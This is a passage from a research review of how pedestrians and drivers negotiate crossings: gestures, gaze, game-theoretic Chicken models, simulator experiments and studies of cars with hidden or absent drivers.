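In Lee and colleagues' data, 24% of drivers on the Munich road without a crossing accelerated, as did 18% at the Leeds junction. Some may have sped up to tell the pedestrian not to cross, but the data do not show how many. Drivers also accelerate when the queue ahead clears or after a bend, and observers on the pavement cannot tell which reason applies.

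Braking is just as hard to interpret when there is other traffic. At the Leeds junction, observers recorded 116 drivers slowing because of other vehicles and 59 slowing for the pedestrian being observed. A pedestrian who assumed every slowing car was yielding would have been wrong more often than right. Many pedestrians could still cross safely, because a car in a queue is slow whatever its driver intends, but they had to notice when the queue began to move.

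Risto and colleagues stress that the meaning of a car's movement depends on the road layout, the surrounding traffic and local culture, which makes it difficult to assign each movement a fixed meaning. A driver who stops three metres short of a side road may be yielding to a pedestrian or leaving the junction clear for a lorry.

In a doctoral thesis, Tzigieras (2025) built computer models of what pedestrians believe an approaching vehicle will do. The first based these beliefs only on the vehicle's movement. It matched people's average beliefs fairly well, but did poorly when the vehicle kept a constant speed. Tzigieras therefore suggests that pedestrians rely on their expectations of drivers when the car is far away, and that braking matters more as the car comes nearer. In the second model, the pedestrian expects the driver to do whatever benefits the driver most. If people reason this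 way, the same early braking could reassure a pedestrian at a zebra crossing but puzzle one on a fast main road.

### Slower places

Lee and colleagues warn that drivers and pedestrians may gesture more on slower roads, or when they meet at close range and neither moves. Some of the same researchers tested part of this in *Road user interactions in a shared space setting* (Uttley, Lee and colleagues, 2020). In December 2017, they recorded 66 interactions between a pedestrian and a driver at a car park beside the main railway station in Leeds, where cars generally drove at less than 25 km/h and no rule gave drivers or pedestrians priority.

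Pedestrians gestured in 17% of these interactions, about three times as often as at the six road sites. Of the 52 drivers whose hands the observers could see, six (12%) gestured. Most of the gestures were a thank-you or showed who had right of way. A thank-you usually comes after the driver and pedestrian have settled who goes first, so not all of these gestures helped to decide it.

At the car park, pedestrians went first in 65% of the interactions and drivers in 20%, while in the rest neither had to give way. At the junction in the same city, vehicles went first 62% of the time. The car park's low speeds and steady stream of people walking to their trains probably account for much of the difference.

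In about two-thirds of the interactions the pedestrian looked towards the driver or the car, and drivers responded differently to those who looked.

| | Driver kept speed | Driver slowed without stopping | Driver stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian looked (43) | 35% | 28% | 37% |
| Pedestrian did not look (23) | 17% | 65% | 17% |

Uttley and colleagues suggest that a pedestrian's look prompts the driver to decide clearly whether to stop or carry on. When the pedestrian does not look, the driver cannot tell whether they have noticed the car, so the driver slows down and waits to see what they do. This resembles the 1975 experiment, in which drivers slowed more for people who walked out without looking.

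Whether the pedestrian looked had no detectable effect on who went first. Pedestrians went first in 67% of cases when they looked and 61% when they did not. The sample is small, and the researchers did not record where the pedestrian was standing, which matters because a driver will stop for someone directly in front of the car wherever that person is looking.

Slow traffic does not always produce more gestures. *Communication Between Drivers in a Road Bottleneck Scenario* (Schuler, Quante and colleagues, 2022) analysed videos of 100 encounters between drivers on a street in Braunschweig, Germany, with a 30 km/h limit. The pavement juts out on both sides, so two cars can hardly pass at once, and neither direction has priority. The researchers counted 838 signals of all kinds. Only five were hand gestures, and three of those came after the cars had passed and looked like thanks. Nobody flashed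 their headlights. The cameras, mounted on masts, may have missed some hands behind windscreens but were unlikely to miss headlight flashes.

The Braunschweig drivers rarely needed to gesture, because one of them usually gave way early. In 89% of the encounters in which anyone changed course or speed, the first change was to slow down or pull to the side. The driver who would pass second usually made this change, and it mostly began 20 to 30 metres from the narrow part. Of the drivers who passed first, 42% drove straight on at the same speed.

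In 60% of the encounters, the driver who arrived second went through first. Schuler and colleagues think that drivers coming from the north slowed down in case they had to give way to somebody coming out of a side road north of the bottleneck. The drivers coming the other way may have taken this as an offer to let them go first.

None of these studies reports separately on standoffs in which both people have stopped and are waiting for each other. A wave would be most useful there, because the car's speed no longer shows what the driver intends. The car park figures are only thin evidence that people gesture more in unclear situations.

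### Differences between places

Lee and colleagues found similar results on gestures in the three cities, but less similar results on movement. At the Athens junction, 84% of pedestrians kept their pace as they crossed, compared with 41% in Leeds and 21% in Munich. Pedestrians there were also more likely to say they had used eye contact to show they meant to cross, and more likely to say they had used no information from the car or driver.

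The differences between the cities may not reflect national character, because the pedestrians also differed. In the Athens sample, 65% were men walking alone, compared with 30% in Leeds, where most people at the junction were young adults near the university. Road layout, traffic and weather differed too, so the researchers advise caution. Within Munich alone, the share of drivers who slowed ranged from 0% to 73%, much wider than the range of 17% to 30% across the three cities' junctions.

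Who is crossing can also matter. In the Leeds car park, drivers went first in 13 of 48 interactions with a lone pedestrian and in none of the 18 with a group. Camara and colleagues report that every pedestrian over 60 in their data crossed before the car, but this was probably only two or three people, since Lee and colleagues' table for the same junction lists two of that age.

Yielding varies widely even at zebra crossings, where the law is clear. Sucha, Dostal and Risser (2017), in *Pedestrian-driver communication and decision strategies at marked crossings*, found that 36% of drivers in the Czech city of Olomouc failed to yield, and that car speed and the density of traffic and pedestrians predicted what people did. Uttley and colleagues cite a 1998 Swedish study of a zebra crossing on a 50 km/h road where drivers gave pedestrians priority only 5% of the time.

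They also cite two studies from outside Europe. At 37 intersections in India, pedestrians went first in 54% of interactions on average. At ten crosswalks without lights in the United States, drivers gave way to pedestrians about 12% of the time, but up to 45% of the time when the pedestrian raised a hand or held out an arm.

The American result suggests that a rare gesture can still work well. It agrees with the experiment in Michigan, where a raised hand also made many more drivers yield. In both studies the researchers told the pedestrian when to raise a hand. Around 40 pedestrians at the six European sites gestured unprompted, but Lee and colleagues do not report whether drivers yielded to them more often.

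## The sequential Chicken model and its test with drivers and pedestrians

In Leeds the car went first in most crossings, partly because pedestrians could not count on the driver to stop. An automated vehicle that stops for everybody would remove that doubt, and several researchers have used the game of Chicken to work out what pedestrians would then do. A group at the universities of Leeds and Lincoln rebuilt the game as a series of small steps, which suits the approach to an unmarked intersection better than a single choice does. Researchers at Leeds, including some from that group, have since tested related models on drivers and pedestrians in linked simulators.

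### Cars that always yield

Millard-Ball (2018), in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, used game theory to study how pedestrians would deal with self-driving cars. He modelled two encounters at a crosswalk, according to *driving change*, a magazine piece from UC Santa Cruz, where he then taught planning. In the model, the pedestrian yielded to a car with a human driver but crossed ahead of a self-driving car.

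A pedestrian can be surer that a self-driving car will stop than that a human driver will. Suppose again that a pedestrian loses 1 by waiting and 10,000 by being hit. Stepping out is then worthwhile only if the driver fails to stop less than once in 10,000 times. Millard-Ball (2016), in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles*, points out that some drivers are drunk or distracted, and that most people find this risk too high even when they have the right of way. A self-driving car is never drunk and obeys the law, so a pedestrian who trusts it does best to step out whenever it has room to brake.

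Millard-Ball expects this to slow cars down badly in dense cities, and other cars could exploit the same caution by cutting in. Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles* describes his three possible futures. In one, pedestrians take over city centres and cars drop their passengers at the edge. In another, governments put up fences and fine people who cross where they shouldn't. In the third, people keep driving themselves, because a human driver can still win at Chicken. He doesn't think the first outcome would be a disaster, since planners could use it to build streets for walking.

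Some pedestrians have already behaved as he predicts. Camara, Romano and colleagues (2018), in *Empirical game theory of pedestrian interaction for autonomous vehicles*, describe driverless minibuses that ran for several weeks in La Rochelle in France and Trikala in Greece, and stopped for any obstacle. Once local people had learned this, some pushed in front of the bus, in some cases for fun. Camara, Dickinson and Fox (2021), in *Evaluating Pedestrian Interaction Preferences with a Game Theoretic Autonomous Vehicle*, put the rate at about once every three hours. This would annoy passengers, but it is far from what roboticists call the freezing robot problem, the extreme case in which everyone steps out and the vehicle never moves.

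### Chicken in small steps

Fox, Camara and colleagues (2018), in *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, proposed a model of two road users, each a car or a pedestrian, who approach an unmarked intersection at right angles. The model divides their paths into squares and time into turns. On each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move slowly (one square) or fast (two squares). They cannot stop, steer or signal, and each can observe only the other's position.

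The model has two parameters, the penalty for each turn taken to reach the intersection and the penalty for a crash. Both players have the same penalties and know it. If Y is *y* squares and X is *x* squares from the intersection, their choices lead to one of four new positions.

| | X slow | X fast |
|---|---|---|
| Y slow | (*y* − 1, *x* − 1) | (*y* − 1, *x* − 2) |
| Y fast | (*y* − 2, *x* − 1) | (*y* − 2, *x* − 2) |

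Each new position is the start of another game of the same kind. If *v*(*y*, *x*) stands for what each player can expect to lose from a position when both play as well as possible, then

*v*(*y*, *x*) equals one turn plus the solution of the two-by-two game with entries *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 1), *v*(*y* − 1, *x* − 2), *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 1) and *v*(*y* − 2, *x* − 2).

This defines the value of a position recursively, through the values of later positions. Both players always move forward, so the recursion must end, and it can be solved by working backwards from the intersection.

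Suppose each player loses 1 per turn and 100 in a crash, and the players crash if both reach or pass the intersection on the same turn. When each is one square away, both will arrive on this turn whatever they choose, so they crash and each loses 101.

When both players are two squares away, a player who goes fast arrives now and one who goes slowly arrives next turn. If they choose differently, the fast one loses 1 and the slow one loses 2. If both go fast, they crash and each loses 101. If both go slowly, they are each one square away, so they are certain to crash a turn later and each lose 102. Suppose the other player goes fast with probability *q*. A player who goes fast then loses 1 + 100*q* on average, and one who goes slowly loses 102 − 100*q*. These are equal when *q* is 0.505, and each player then expects to lose 51.5. The chance that both make the same choice, and therefore crash,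 is about one half.

If two players three squares away both go fast, they land one square away and each lose 102 in total. If both go slowly, they land two squares away and each lose 1 + 51.5, or 52.5. If only one goes fast, that player lands one square away and the other lands two squares away. The player behind then has every reason to slow down, so the leader loses 2 in total and the follower 3. If each player goes fast with probability *q*, the expected loss is 2 + 100*q* for going fast and 52.5 − 49.5*q* for going slowly. These are equal when *q* is 0.338. Repeating the calculation gives the other rows of this table.

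| Squares from the intersection | Chance that a player slows on this turn | Chance of an eventual crash | Average loss for each player |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45% | 1.3% | 7.2 |
| 5 | 61% | 13% | 16.1 |
| 4 | 59% | 20% | 22.8 |
| 3 | 66% | 33% | 35.8 |
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 51.5 |

Players who are still equally far from the intersection become more inclined to slow down as they approach it, apart from small fluctuations and the last step, where slowing no longer helps if the other player also slows. Camara and Fox (2022), in *Unfreezing autonomous vehicles with game theory, proxemics, and trust*, found the same rise in their simulations.

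Fox and colleagues conclude that when position is the only signal, the best strategy for both players must leave some chance of a crash. In the worked example, this chance depends little on how bad the crash is. Even if a crash were as bad as losing a million turns, players starting ten squares out would still crash about once in 89 encounters. They can avoid a crash only by choosing differently, and identical players can do that only by luck. They will crash if both always slow down or if neither ever does. Camara, Romano and colleagues make a similar point about polite road users, who get closer to a collision as each tries to let the other go.

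The example also exaggerates the danger. In the single-decision game with the same payoffs, the chance of a crash was one in 10,000, because two people who both yielded only lost time. Sequential Chicken does not allow players to stop. Camara and colleagues explain that two players who could stop might wait for each other forever, and the mathematics works only if the game ends. Drivers and pedestrians do stop, and a standoff at the kerb injures nobody. The model is therefore better evidence that position is a poor signal between equals than of how often people would crash.

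A second signal would reduce the players' losses. If both players could see a coin toss when they were ten squares out, and the loser of the toss slowed for one turn, the winner would lose 5 and the other player 6. The average loss would fall from 7.2 to 5.5, and nobody would crash. Fox and colleagues suggest adding other forms of signalling to the model for this reason. The signal would not have to be explicit, because in practice road users differ in speed and distance, and those differences usually settle who yields.

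### When one side has more to lose

Each position also has lopsided solutions, in which one player always goes fast and the other always slows. The model excludes these when the players are identical, since neither has more reason to slow than the other. Camara and colleagues describe the procedure for selecting a solution, called meta-strategy convergence, in *Towards pedestrian-AV interaction*. It starts from an equal mixture of the reasonable solutions, then has each player repeatedly respond to the other's average behaviour so far, until both settle.

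This procedure avoids the mixed equilibrium's strange prediction that a pedestrian with more to lose steps out more often than the driver goes. In a one-decision game where a crash means a loss of 10,000 for the pedestrian and 100 for the driver, averaging the three solutions leads each player to expect at first that the other will go about a third of the time, so both yield. As they keep yielding, each comes to expect less aggression from the other. The driver will go once the expected chance of the pedestrian stepping out falls below 1 in 100, while the pedestrian needs the driver's chance of going to fall below 1 in 10,000. The driver reaches the threshold first and goes, and the pedestrian never has reason to stop waiting.

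Camara and Fox also report that the weaker party tends to yield more in the sequential game. They note that it is therefore rational for people in a hurry to buy heavy cars, at least until everyone else has one, and suggest that governments could use taxes to remove this advantage.

### Whether a car may threaten

Human drivers do not always let pedestrians go first. They drive straight at people who dawdle in front of them, or even speed up. Fox, Camara and their colleagues argue that an automated vehicle that always yields loses this influence over pedestrians, so it needs some credible threat. By the arithmetic above, waiting would be worthwhile for pedestrians if the car failed to stop slightly more than once in 10,000 encounters.

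Camara and Fox, who make this argument most fully, also give the objections to it. A programmer who decided in advance that a car should sometimes hit people might be guilty of murder, whereas a crash caused by a mistake would be manslaughter at worst. Engineers have a professional duty to keep the public safe, and there is almost no precedent for civilian machines that deliberately harm people, even to benefit others. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, considered the model in its 2019 study of automated vehicles.

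The researchers would replace the crash with a milder, more frequent penalty. This can still deter pedestrians if the penalty's size multiplied by its probability exceeds their dislike of waiting. For example, a penalty that a pedestrian dislikes as much as 20 turns of waiting must follow more than one step in 20. Camara and Fox mention horns, jets of water and pictures of the offender on a video screen, and refer to reports that Chinese cities have used sprays and public shaming against jaywalkers. They accept that the legal status of even small harms is unclear, and compare the issue to the 2014 controversy over a Facebook experiment that deliberately showed some users sadder news without asking them.

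Camara and Fox favour making the pedestrian uncomfortable by driving close. They divide the road in front of a moving car into zones. The car needs a distance of *vt* + *v*²/(2μ*g*) to stop, where *v* is its speed, *t* the reaction time of its driver or computer, μ the grip of its tyres and *g* gravity. A pedestrian crossing the car's width, *w*, at walking speed *u* needs the car to be at least *vt* + *wv*/*u* away. For a car 1.8 metres wide doing 30 km/h, with a one-second reaction time on both sides, a grip of 0.7 and a walking speed of 1.1 metres per second, these distances are about 13 and 22 metres. Between them, the car can still stop but the pedestrian cannot get clear. Camara and Fox call this the trust zone. A car that enters it makes the pedestrian depend on its brakes, and its driver has what Schelling called the last clear chance.

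The car is safe there only if its brakes and sensors work, and a frightened pedestrian may jump the wrong way. All these penalties also affect people they shouldn't. A person who steps out at a junction may be doing what the law provides for, under Rule H2 or, in Oregon, once they have a foot on the road. A child or somebody with dementia will be frightened but not deterred.

The cars may also need less of a threat than the model implies. A pedestrian must be more than 99.99% sure that the car will stop before stepping out, and people who have never seen this particular car brake for anyone may not be that sure. Doubt about whether the sensors have noticed them would then make them wait, even if nobody programmed a threat. That doubt would fade as people got used to the cars, as it did around the minibuses. Millard-Ball's remedies, better streets or enforcement against people who obstruct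 traffic, would still be available then, and neither requires a car to harm anybody.

### What people lose in a game and in a headset

Sequential Chicken does not specify how much people mind a crash compared with a delay, so Camara and colleagues tried to measure this. They had pairs of people play the game and recorded every move. For many combinations of crash and delay penalties, they worked out the best strategy and calculated how probable the recorded moves would be under it, allowing for some random moves. Their estimate was the combination that made the recorded moves most probable.

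Sixteen people played it as a board game, on a cross-shaped board with ten squares to the intersection. On each turn, both players secretly chose a card marked 1 or 2, showed it, and moved that many squares. In half of the games, the first player across won two chocolates and the other won one, but neither won any if they collided. Players collided more often when there were chocolates to win.

Another 18 people, all computer science staff or students at Lincoln, played the game on foot in pairs, on a floor marked in 40-centimetre squares, while a laser scanner tracked them. They also moved in turns, which the experimenter called about every two seconds. In *Continuous Game Theory Pedestrian Modelling Method for Autonomous Vehicles* (Camara, Cosar and colleagues, 2020), 18 people simply walked towards the crossing point from six metres away, but tracking faults left only 14 usable encounters.

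In 2021, participants wore virtual-reality headsets and crossed a road in front of a car that played sequential Chicken against them. The car started 40 metres away and drove at 30 km/h or, when it yielded, 15 km/h. The pedestrian began about four metres from the crossing point. Eleven people took part in one experiment and nine in another, where the researchers also asked which car settings felt most natural. Six people met a small vehicle that could slow to 4 km/h on a park path. Some people took part in more than one experiment, and the researchers did not tell participants that the car drove itself.

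| Experiment | Estimated cost of a crash | Estimated cost of one turn |
|---|---|---|
| Board game | 0 | 30 |
| Walking in turns | 30 | 45 |
| Walking freely | 220 | 465 |
| Virtual reality (all three) | 330 | 0 |

In the laboratory, people behaved as if losing time was worse than colliding. A turn lasted 0.09 seconds when they walked freely, so by the estimate a collision was about as bad as a 0.04-second delay. The researchers attribute this to the setting, since the players knew the laboratory was safe, the person they might bump into was another volunteer, and many probably treated the game as a race.

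Camara and colleagues found that only 11% of moves in the walking games had to be treated as random, and took this as a sign that the model describes people well. But a rule as simple as "walk quickly" might have fitted the moves about as well. With the estimated penalties of 30 for a crash and 45 for a turn, a player who starts ten squares out does best to go fast all the way and accept the collision, so the game is no longer Chicken.

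In virtual reality the order was reversed. Pedestrians in the first experiment went ahead of the car in only 6 of 55 encounters, and most slowed as soon as they saw it. Camara and colleagues take this as evidence that virtual reality is much more realistic than the laboratory games, which seems right. The figure of 330 is less informative, because they concede that their data cannot distinguish it from an infinitely bad crash. The value of zero for time means only that the participants were willing to wait. The estimate was the same in the park, even though pedestrians there went first in 34% of encounters, compared with about 10% in the other two experiments. The pedestrians in the park were responding to a car that slowed to walking pace, which the estimate did not reflect.

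Participants also compared cars that updated their choice of speed every 0.02, 0.5 or 1 second. Participants preferred different intervals, with an average of about a third of a second both on the road and in the park. Some later rejected settings that they had approved several times.

The two costs are meant to describe what a person wants, but they were completely different in the board game and the headset experiment. Designers who used either set in an automated vehicle would have to assume that people on the street were in the same frame of mind as the volunteers.

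### Thirty-two drivers and thirty-two pedestrians

In those experiments, each participant faced another walker or a computer. Kalantari, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Driver-Pedestrian Interactions at Unsignalized Crossings*, instead paired 32 drivers with 32 pedestrians in a shared virtual street. Each driver sat in a real Jaguar mounted on a moving platform inside a projection dome, and each pedestrian walked in a nine-metre-long room with the street projected on its walls and floor. The two saw each other move in real time.

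The pedestrian waited behind a bus stop that hid the approaching car, and stepped to the kerb when a tone sounded. The car was then three to seven seconds away. Half of the trials took place at a zebra crossing and half on an unmarked stretch of road. Each pair completed 40 trials. The researchers told both participants to imagine that they were late for an important meeting but wanted to stay safe. They also asked drivers to keep to 30 mph as they normally would, and reminded them that pedestrians have priority at a zebra.

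At the zebra crossing, nine of the 32 pedestrians went first in every trial. The rest sometimes waited at the two shortest gaps but always went first at the longer ones. On the unmarked road, only three pedestrians ever went first at the shortest gap and seven at the next. Three never went first at all. Pedestrians could therefore respond differently to the same gap, and the zebra crossing changed what nearly all of them did.

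Kalantari and colleagues then compared five models of who went first. One is a logit model that doesn't use game theory and predicts the pedestrian's choice from the size of the gap, the time spent waiting and the type of crossing. The other four combine two ways of scoring the outcomes with two ways of solving the game. The first scoring, taken from earlier researchers, counts the risk of a conflict, which rises as the gap shrinks, and the time lost by waiting. In the new scoring, going first without priority carries an extra risk, and the party that waits also loses the time the other takes to pass. The researchers gave priority to the pedestrian at the zebra crossing and to the driver on the unmarked road.

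One solution to the game was the mixed equilibrium, a type of Nash equilibrium (a stable outcome). The alternative was a model from behavioural game theory, which tries to describe how people reason in games. This table compares their fits.

| | Mixed Nash equilibrium | Behavioural model |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier scoring | Baseline, poor at both crossings | Clearly better at the zebra, slightly better on the unmarked road |
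| New scoring | Worst of all on the unmarked road | Best at both crossings |

Compared with the baseline, the best model cut the root mean squared error, a measure of the typical difference between predicted and observed probabilities, by 70% at the zebra crossing and 67% on the unmarked road. The logit model came second, so much of what pedestrians did could be predicted from the gap to the vehicle and whether the crossing was marked, without assuming that they reasoned about the driver.

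### What the behavioural model adds

The winning solution method is the dual accumulator, which Golman, Bhatia and Kane published in 2020. It models each person as thinking in steps. A pedestrian starts with no preference, estimates how likely the driver is to go, and leans towards going or waiting, whichever looks better given that estimate. The driver does the same at the same time. As each person's preference shifts, the other's estimate changes, and the process continues until neither preference changes.

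One setting in the behavioural model controls how quickly people revise their views, and another controls how consistently they choose the better option. If the second setting multiplied by the advantage of waiting equals 1, the pedestrian waits 73% of the time, and if it equals 3, 95% of the time. In ordinary game theory, players always choose the better option, however small its advantage. The behavioural model allows them to choose the worse one occasionally, and more often when the options are close in value.

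It also makes people respond to their own stakes. In a mixed equilibrium, the probability that a pedestrian goes depends only on the driver's stakes, because it is set at the value that leaves the driver indifferent between going and yielding. Kalantari and colleagues see this as an inherent limitation of the method, and think it unlikely that another way of scoring the outcomes, solved in the same way, would do better than their model.

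Their title goes further and says that these interactions "Are Not in Line With the Nash Equilibrium". The experiment supports a narrower claim, that the pairs did not behave as if they were choosing at random to keep each other guessing, which few people would have expected them to do. Chicken has other Nash equilibria besides the mixed one, and in one of them the pedestrian always goes and the driver always waits. At the zebra crossing, nine of the pairs always behaved this way, and most of the others did at the longer gaps. Both parties know from the zebra crossing which of these equilibria to expect, just as they did from the coin.

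Kalantari and colleagues measured the errors on the same trials they had used to fit the models, and fitted the scoring separately for each pair, so the 70% improvement describes how well the model reproduces behaviour it was fitted to. They recommend testing it on large datasets from real streets. The unmarked road in the simulator was also straight, with no cars turning into side roads.

The behavioural model needs more steps to settle some encounters than others, and the researchers compared the number of steps with how long each pedestrian took to start walking. The correlation was 0.213, which is statistically significant but accounts for less than 5% of the variation. The model receives the gap and the type of crossing at the start of the encounter and no new information after that. It therefore cannot account for a car that begins to brake two seconds later, which would be very useful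 information for a pedestrian at the kerb.

### Where a look would fit

None of these models includes gaze. Sequential Chicken rules out all communication except position, and the virtual car tracked only the participant's position, so it responded the same way whether a pedestrian stared at it or looked at the ground. Kalantari's drivers saw the pedestrian as 14 pink spheres, one for each marker on the body, so they could not make eye contact. The 32 pairs still settled 40 crossings each. They may have done so less smoothly than if the drivers had seen faces, but the experiment had no such condition for comparison.

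The Leeds and Lincoln group did record looks in the street. Its list of 74 features of crossings in Leeds, which Camara and Fox reprint, includes a pedestrian looking at the vehicle and a driver's head turning towards the pedestrian. Camara and Fox propose that an automated vehicle should drive normally until it has seen seven to ten such features, then use them to estimate how assertive the pedestrian is. In their proposal, the car uses a look to learn about the pedestrian's preferences, but the look has no effect on the game itself.

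A look could affect the game more directly if one player might not have seen the other. In the worked example, a pedestrian three squares away does equally well by going or slowing when the driver goes fast 34% of the time. An oblivious driver always goes fast, so any suspicion that the driver is oblivious raises the pedestrian's estimate above 34% and makes slowing the better choice. Schelling's tactic of looking away would work this way in the model. Eye contact would remove the suspicion and restore the original chance of a crash, unless it also hinted at who was going to slow.

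More recent modelling has focused on other gaps, such as the pedestrian's beliefs about the driver in Tzigieras's 2025 thesis. *Choose Your Game Wisely* (2026), which covers encounters between vehicles, notes that researchers have not systematically checked against real driving whether the players in such games move simultaneously or take turns. The order of moves also matters for gaze, because a driver who looks before braking gives the pedestrian something to react to before the car slows.

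Linked simulators would be a good place to test this. Researchers could replace the pink spheres with a figure whose head turns with the pedestrian's, hide the head in half of the trials, and see whether hiding it changed how the same pairs settled the same gaps.

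## Crossing in front of a car with no visible driver

Pedestrians crossing in front of a driverless car have no driver's face to look at. Researchers began studying this situation before driverless taxis existed, by hiding the driver. Most people walked in front of the apparently empty car much as they would in front of any other, so long as it stopped and stayed stopped. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities, and the people who encounter them regularly are more divided.

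### A driver dressed as a car seat

*Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) describes a Wizard of Oz study at Stanford University, in which a hidden person did what participants believed a machine was doing. The driver wore a costume made of wire mesh, papier-mâché and an ordinary seat cover, which made the driver's seat of the Volkswagen look empty from outside. The driver looked out through black see-through fabric and steered with the bottom of the wheel. The researchers also added prop sensors and stickers reading "Stanford Autonomous Car".

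The study took place at two sites on the campus. At one, cars leaving a car park crossed a busy pavement, where they had to stop for people on foot. A coordinator told the driver by radio when somebody was coming, so that the car would arrive just as the person was about to cross. The other was a traffic circle full of cyclists. Over three days in the winter of 2015, cameras recorded 49 people at the car park and 18 at the circle. Interviewers questioned 30 people afterwards.

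Of those 30, 24 had noticed that there was no driver, four were unsure and two had not noticed. Twenty-six thought the car was driving itself, so at least two believed this without being sure the seat was empty, presumably because of the stickers and sensors. The car passed close by, and the label on its door gave people a reason to look inside. Moore and colleagues, who hid a driver in a 2019 study, thought few people would have noticed without the props.

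The driver drove conservatively on the first day. On the second day, the car approached faster and stopped later. After stopping, it briefly moved forward as the pedestrian was about to cross, to imitate a faulty detection system.

Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided crossing in front of the car by walking round it. Both did so on the second day, and both looked for a driver to clear up what the car was doing. Others slowed down or stopped briefly, though the researchers don't count them. One said, "I waited for a while to see what it's going to do", and described starting to cross, then stopping again when the car moved. Only one person seemed upset, and that person said a human driver would have annoyed them more. Of the 22 who told interviewers whether the car had behaved as they expected, 19 said it had. People in a hurry didn't stop to be interviewed, so annoyed people may be missing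 from that count.

The absence of a visible driver seems to have mattered mainly when pedestrians couldn't make sense of the car's movement. They crossed while it stood still, but looked for a driver when it lurched.

The study had no ordinary car for comparison, so its conclusion that people crossed normally rests on the judgement of seven researchers who watched video. People walked round the car in two of 67 cases, so the true share who would do so could be as high as one in ten, and higher for a car that lurches. The setting also made crossing easy because every car leaving the car park had to stop. Pedestrians at an unmarked intersection on a main road can't assume that the next car will stop.

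Rothenbücher and colleagues argue that pedestrians communicate with drivers partly to make them comply and partly to learn that the driver has noticed them. A computer has no moods to influence, so they think the first purpose disappears: "We do not need to give robots 'the look.'" That is right for a car that would stop for anyone at the kerb, whereas the French drivers who stopped more often for a staring pedestrian might otherwise have driven on. But software that estimates whether somebody is about to step out could well respond to a turned head, which computer vision researchers have built systems to detect.

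Pedestrians at Stanford managed to cross without confirmation that the driver had noticed them. The researchers suggest that pedestrians have had practice at this, because they often can't see the driver at night. The MIT photographs suggest that they often can't see the driver by day either.

### Hidden drivers in Europe

In *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors*, Li, Currano and colleagues (2020) repeated the method in the Netherlands with 130 people and compared the results with earlier ones from the United States and Mexico. Dutch pedestrians also took the car for a self-driving one and changed their behaviour when they met it. Groups looked at it longer than people on their own did. They looked at an ordinary car for less time than lone pedestrians did, perhaps because people in a group leave some of the checking to each other.

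A longer look at a car with no visible driver may come from curiosity rather than a search for the driver's eyes, and people in groups can discuss what they see.

In a second study, Li and colleagues showed videos of hidden-driver cars to 101 people online. These viewers were less likely to believe that the car was driving itself than people who saw one in the street. Of the factors examined, only noticing that there was no driver significantly predicted this belief. Many participants in experiments that use videos of a "driverless" car may therefore think that somebody is driving it.

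*I, AV* (Large, Hallewell and colleagues, 2023) reports that some British pedestrians gestured to a car with no visible driver, apparently to show that they meant to cross or to thank it. Thanking the car after it has yielded can't affect the outcome, so it is probably habit. Signalling an intention to cross might also be habit, or the pedestrian might believe that the car's cameras would detect the gesture.

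### Why people who say they would wait still cross

Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2017) got what looks like the opposite result with 13 participants. They hid the real steering wheel of a right-hand-drive car and fitted a dummy wheel on the left, so that the person sitting there seemed to be driving. Many participants said they would not cross in front of a driverless vehicle because nothing would confirm that it had detected them. Most were willing to cross when the person at the dummy wheel made eye contact.

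Those answers and the Stanford videos can both be accurate. Someone who says they need confirmation is probably imagining a car that is still approaching. At Stanford the car stopped in front of people, and that may be all the confirmation the respondents meant. Years later, an American who encounters driverless taxis told interviewers that the car brakes when somebody is in range, and "in that way it communicates that it sees me".

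A refusal to cross can also be temporary. Someone may mean that they won't cross yet, then wait two seconds to see whether the car stays put, and cross. They have done what they said they would do, but on video they look like anyone else who crossed. Some of the Stanford pedestrians waited like this.

The dummy wheel may have raised the participants' standards, because they could compare the alternatives with an attentive driver. A person in the driver's seat who looks elsewhere is also stronger evidence that nobody is paying attention than an empty seat is. In the Delft animations, too, people felt less safe with a driver who looked at them and then turned away than with one who never looked.

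People also lose no time by telling a researcher that they would wait, whereas waiting would have delayed the students at Stanford, who were walking to lectures or lunch along a pavement where they had priority. With only 13 people, two or three different answers could have turned "many" into "some". A better test would be to ask people whether they would cross in front of a driverless car and then, a week or two later, send a hidden-driver car past the same people.

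Pedestrians in London have started to encounter a real version of the dummy wheel. The Irish Times' *Driverless robotaxis try their luck on London's narrow streets* (2026) describes a trip in a Ford equipped by Wayve, in which the driver's hands rested in his lap while the steering wheel turned itself, including at pedestrian crossings. If such a driver glanced at someone on the kerb, that person could learn little from it about what the software was about to do, but could learn more if the driver were ready to take over.

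### When the car stops and then goes

Real automated vehicles also make the lurch that the Stanford driver acted out. *The Halting Problem* (Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, 2023) analyses 18 hours of footage from 70 YouTube videos of self-driving cars (University of Copenhagen, 2023). In one video, a family of four is standing at the kerb of an American residential street with no pedestrian crossing (Inside Autonomous Vehicles, *Self-driving vehicles fall short on understanding social interactions*). The car slows as it approaches. The two adults wave it on, but it stops beside them for 11 seconds. When the family starts to cross, the car moves off, and they jump back onto the pavement. A person in the back seat winds down the window and shouts, "Sorry, self-driving car!"

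The adults waved to offer to wait, but the car didn't go ahead. The family then relied on the car's movement, as pedestrians in Leeds and Munich do. Eleven seconds at a standstill would normally mean that a driver is yielding, but here it didn't. A human driver who had changed their mind could at least have waved or pointed, whereas the person in the back could only apologise.

Drivers have the same difficulty with these cars. *Walking with Robots* (2026) summarises cases from Brown's work in which a self-driving car appeared to be waiting for another car, then set off just as the other one did. It was unclear which car was yielding, and both got stuck for a moment. Two identical players in sequential Chicken fail in the same way when they make the same choice on the same turn.

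People post videos on YouTube because something odd has happened, so the footage shows how these encounters go wrong but not how often. The cars have also changed since 2023, but Brown, who leads a research project on the subject, still regarded the problem as unsolved in February 2026. In Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026), he explains that people show their intentions by driving slowly or quickly, and that computers struggle with this kind of interaction.

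A car that moves off too early is also a problem for people already in the road, whom researchers have studied less. *Modelling Pedestrian Behaviour in Autonomous Vehicle Encounters Using Naturalistic Dataset* (2026) points out that studies of how long pedestrians wait before stepping out can't capture how they speed up or slow down while crossing. It models those changes moment by moment as automated vehicles approach.

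### What people who meet driverless taxis report

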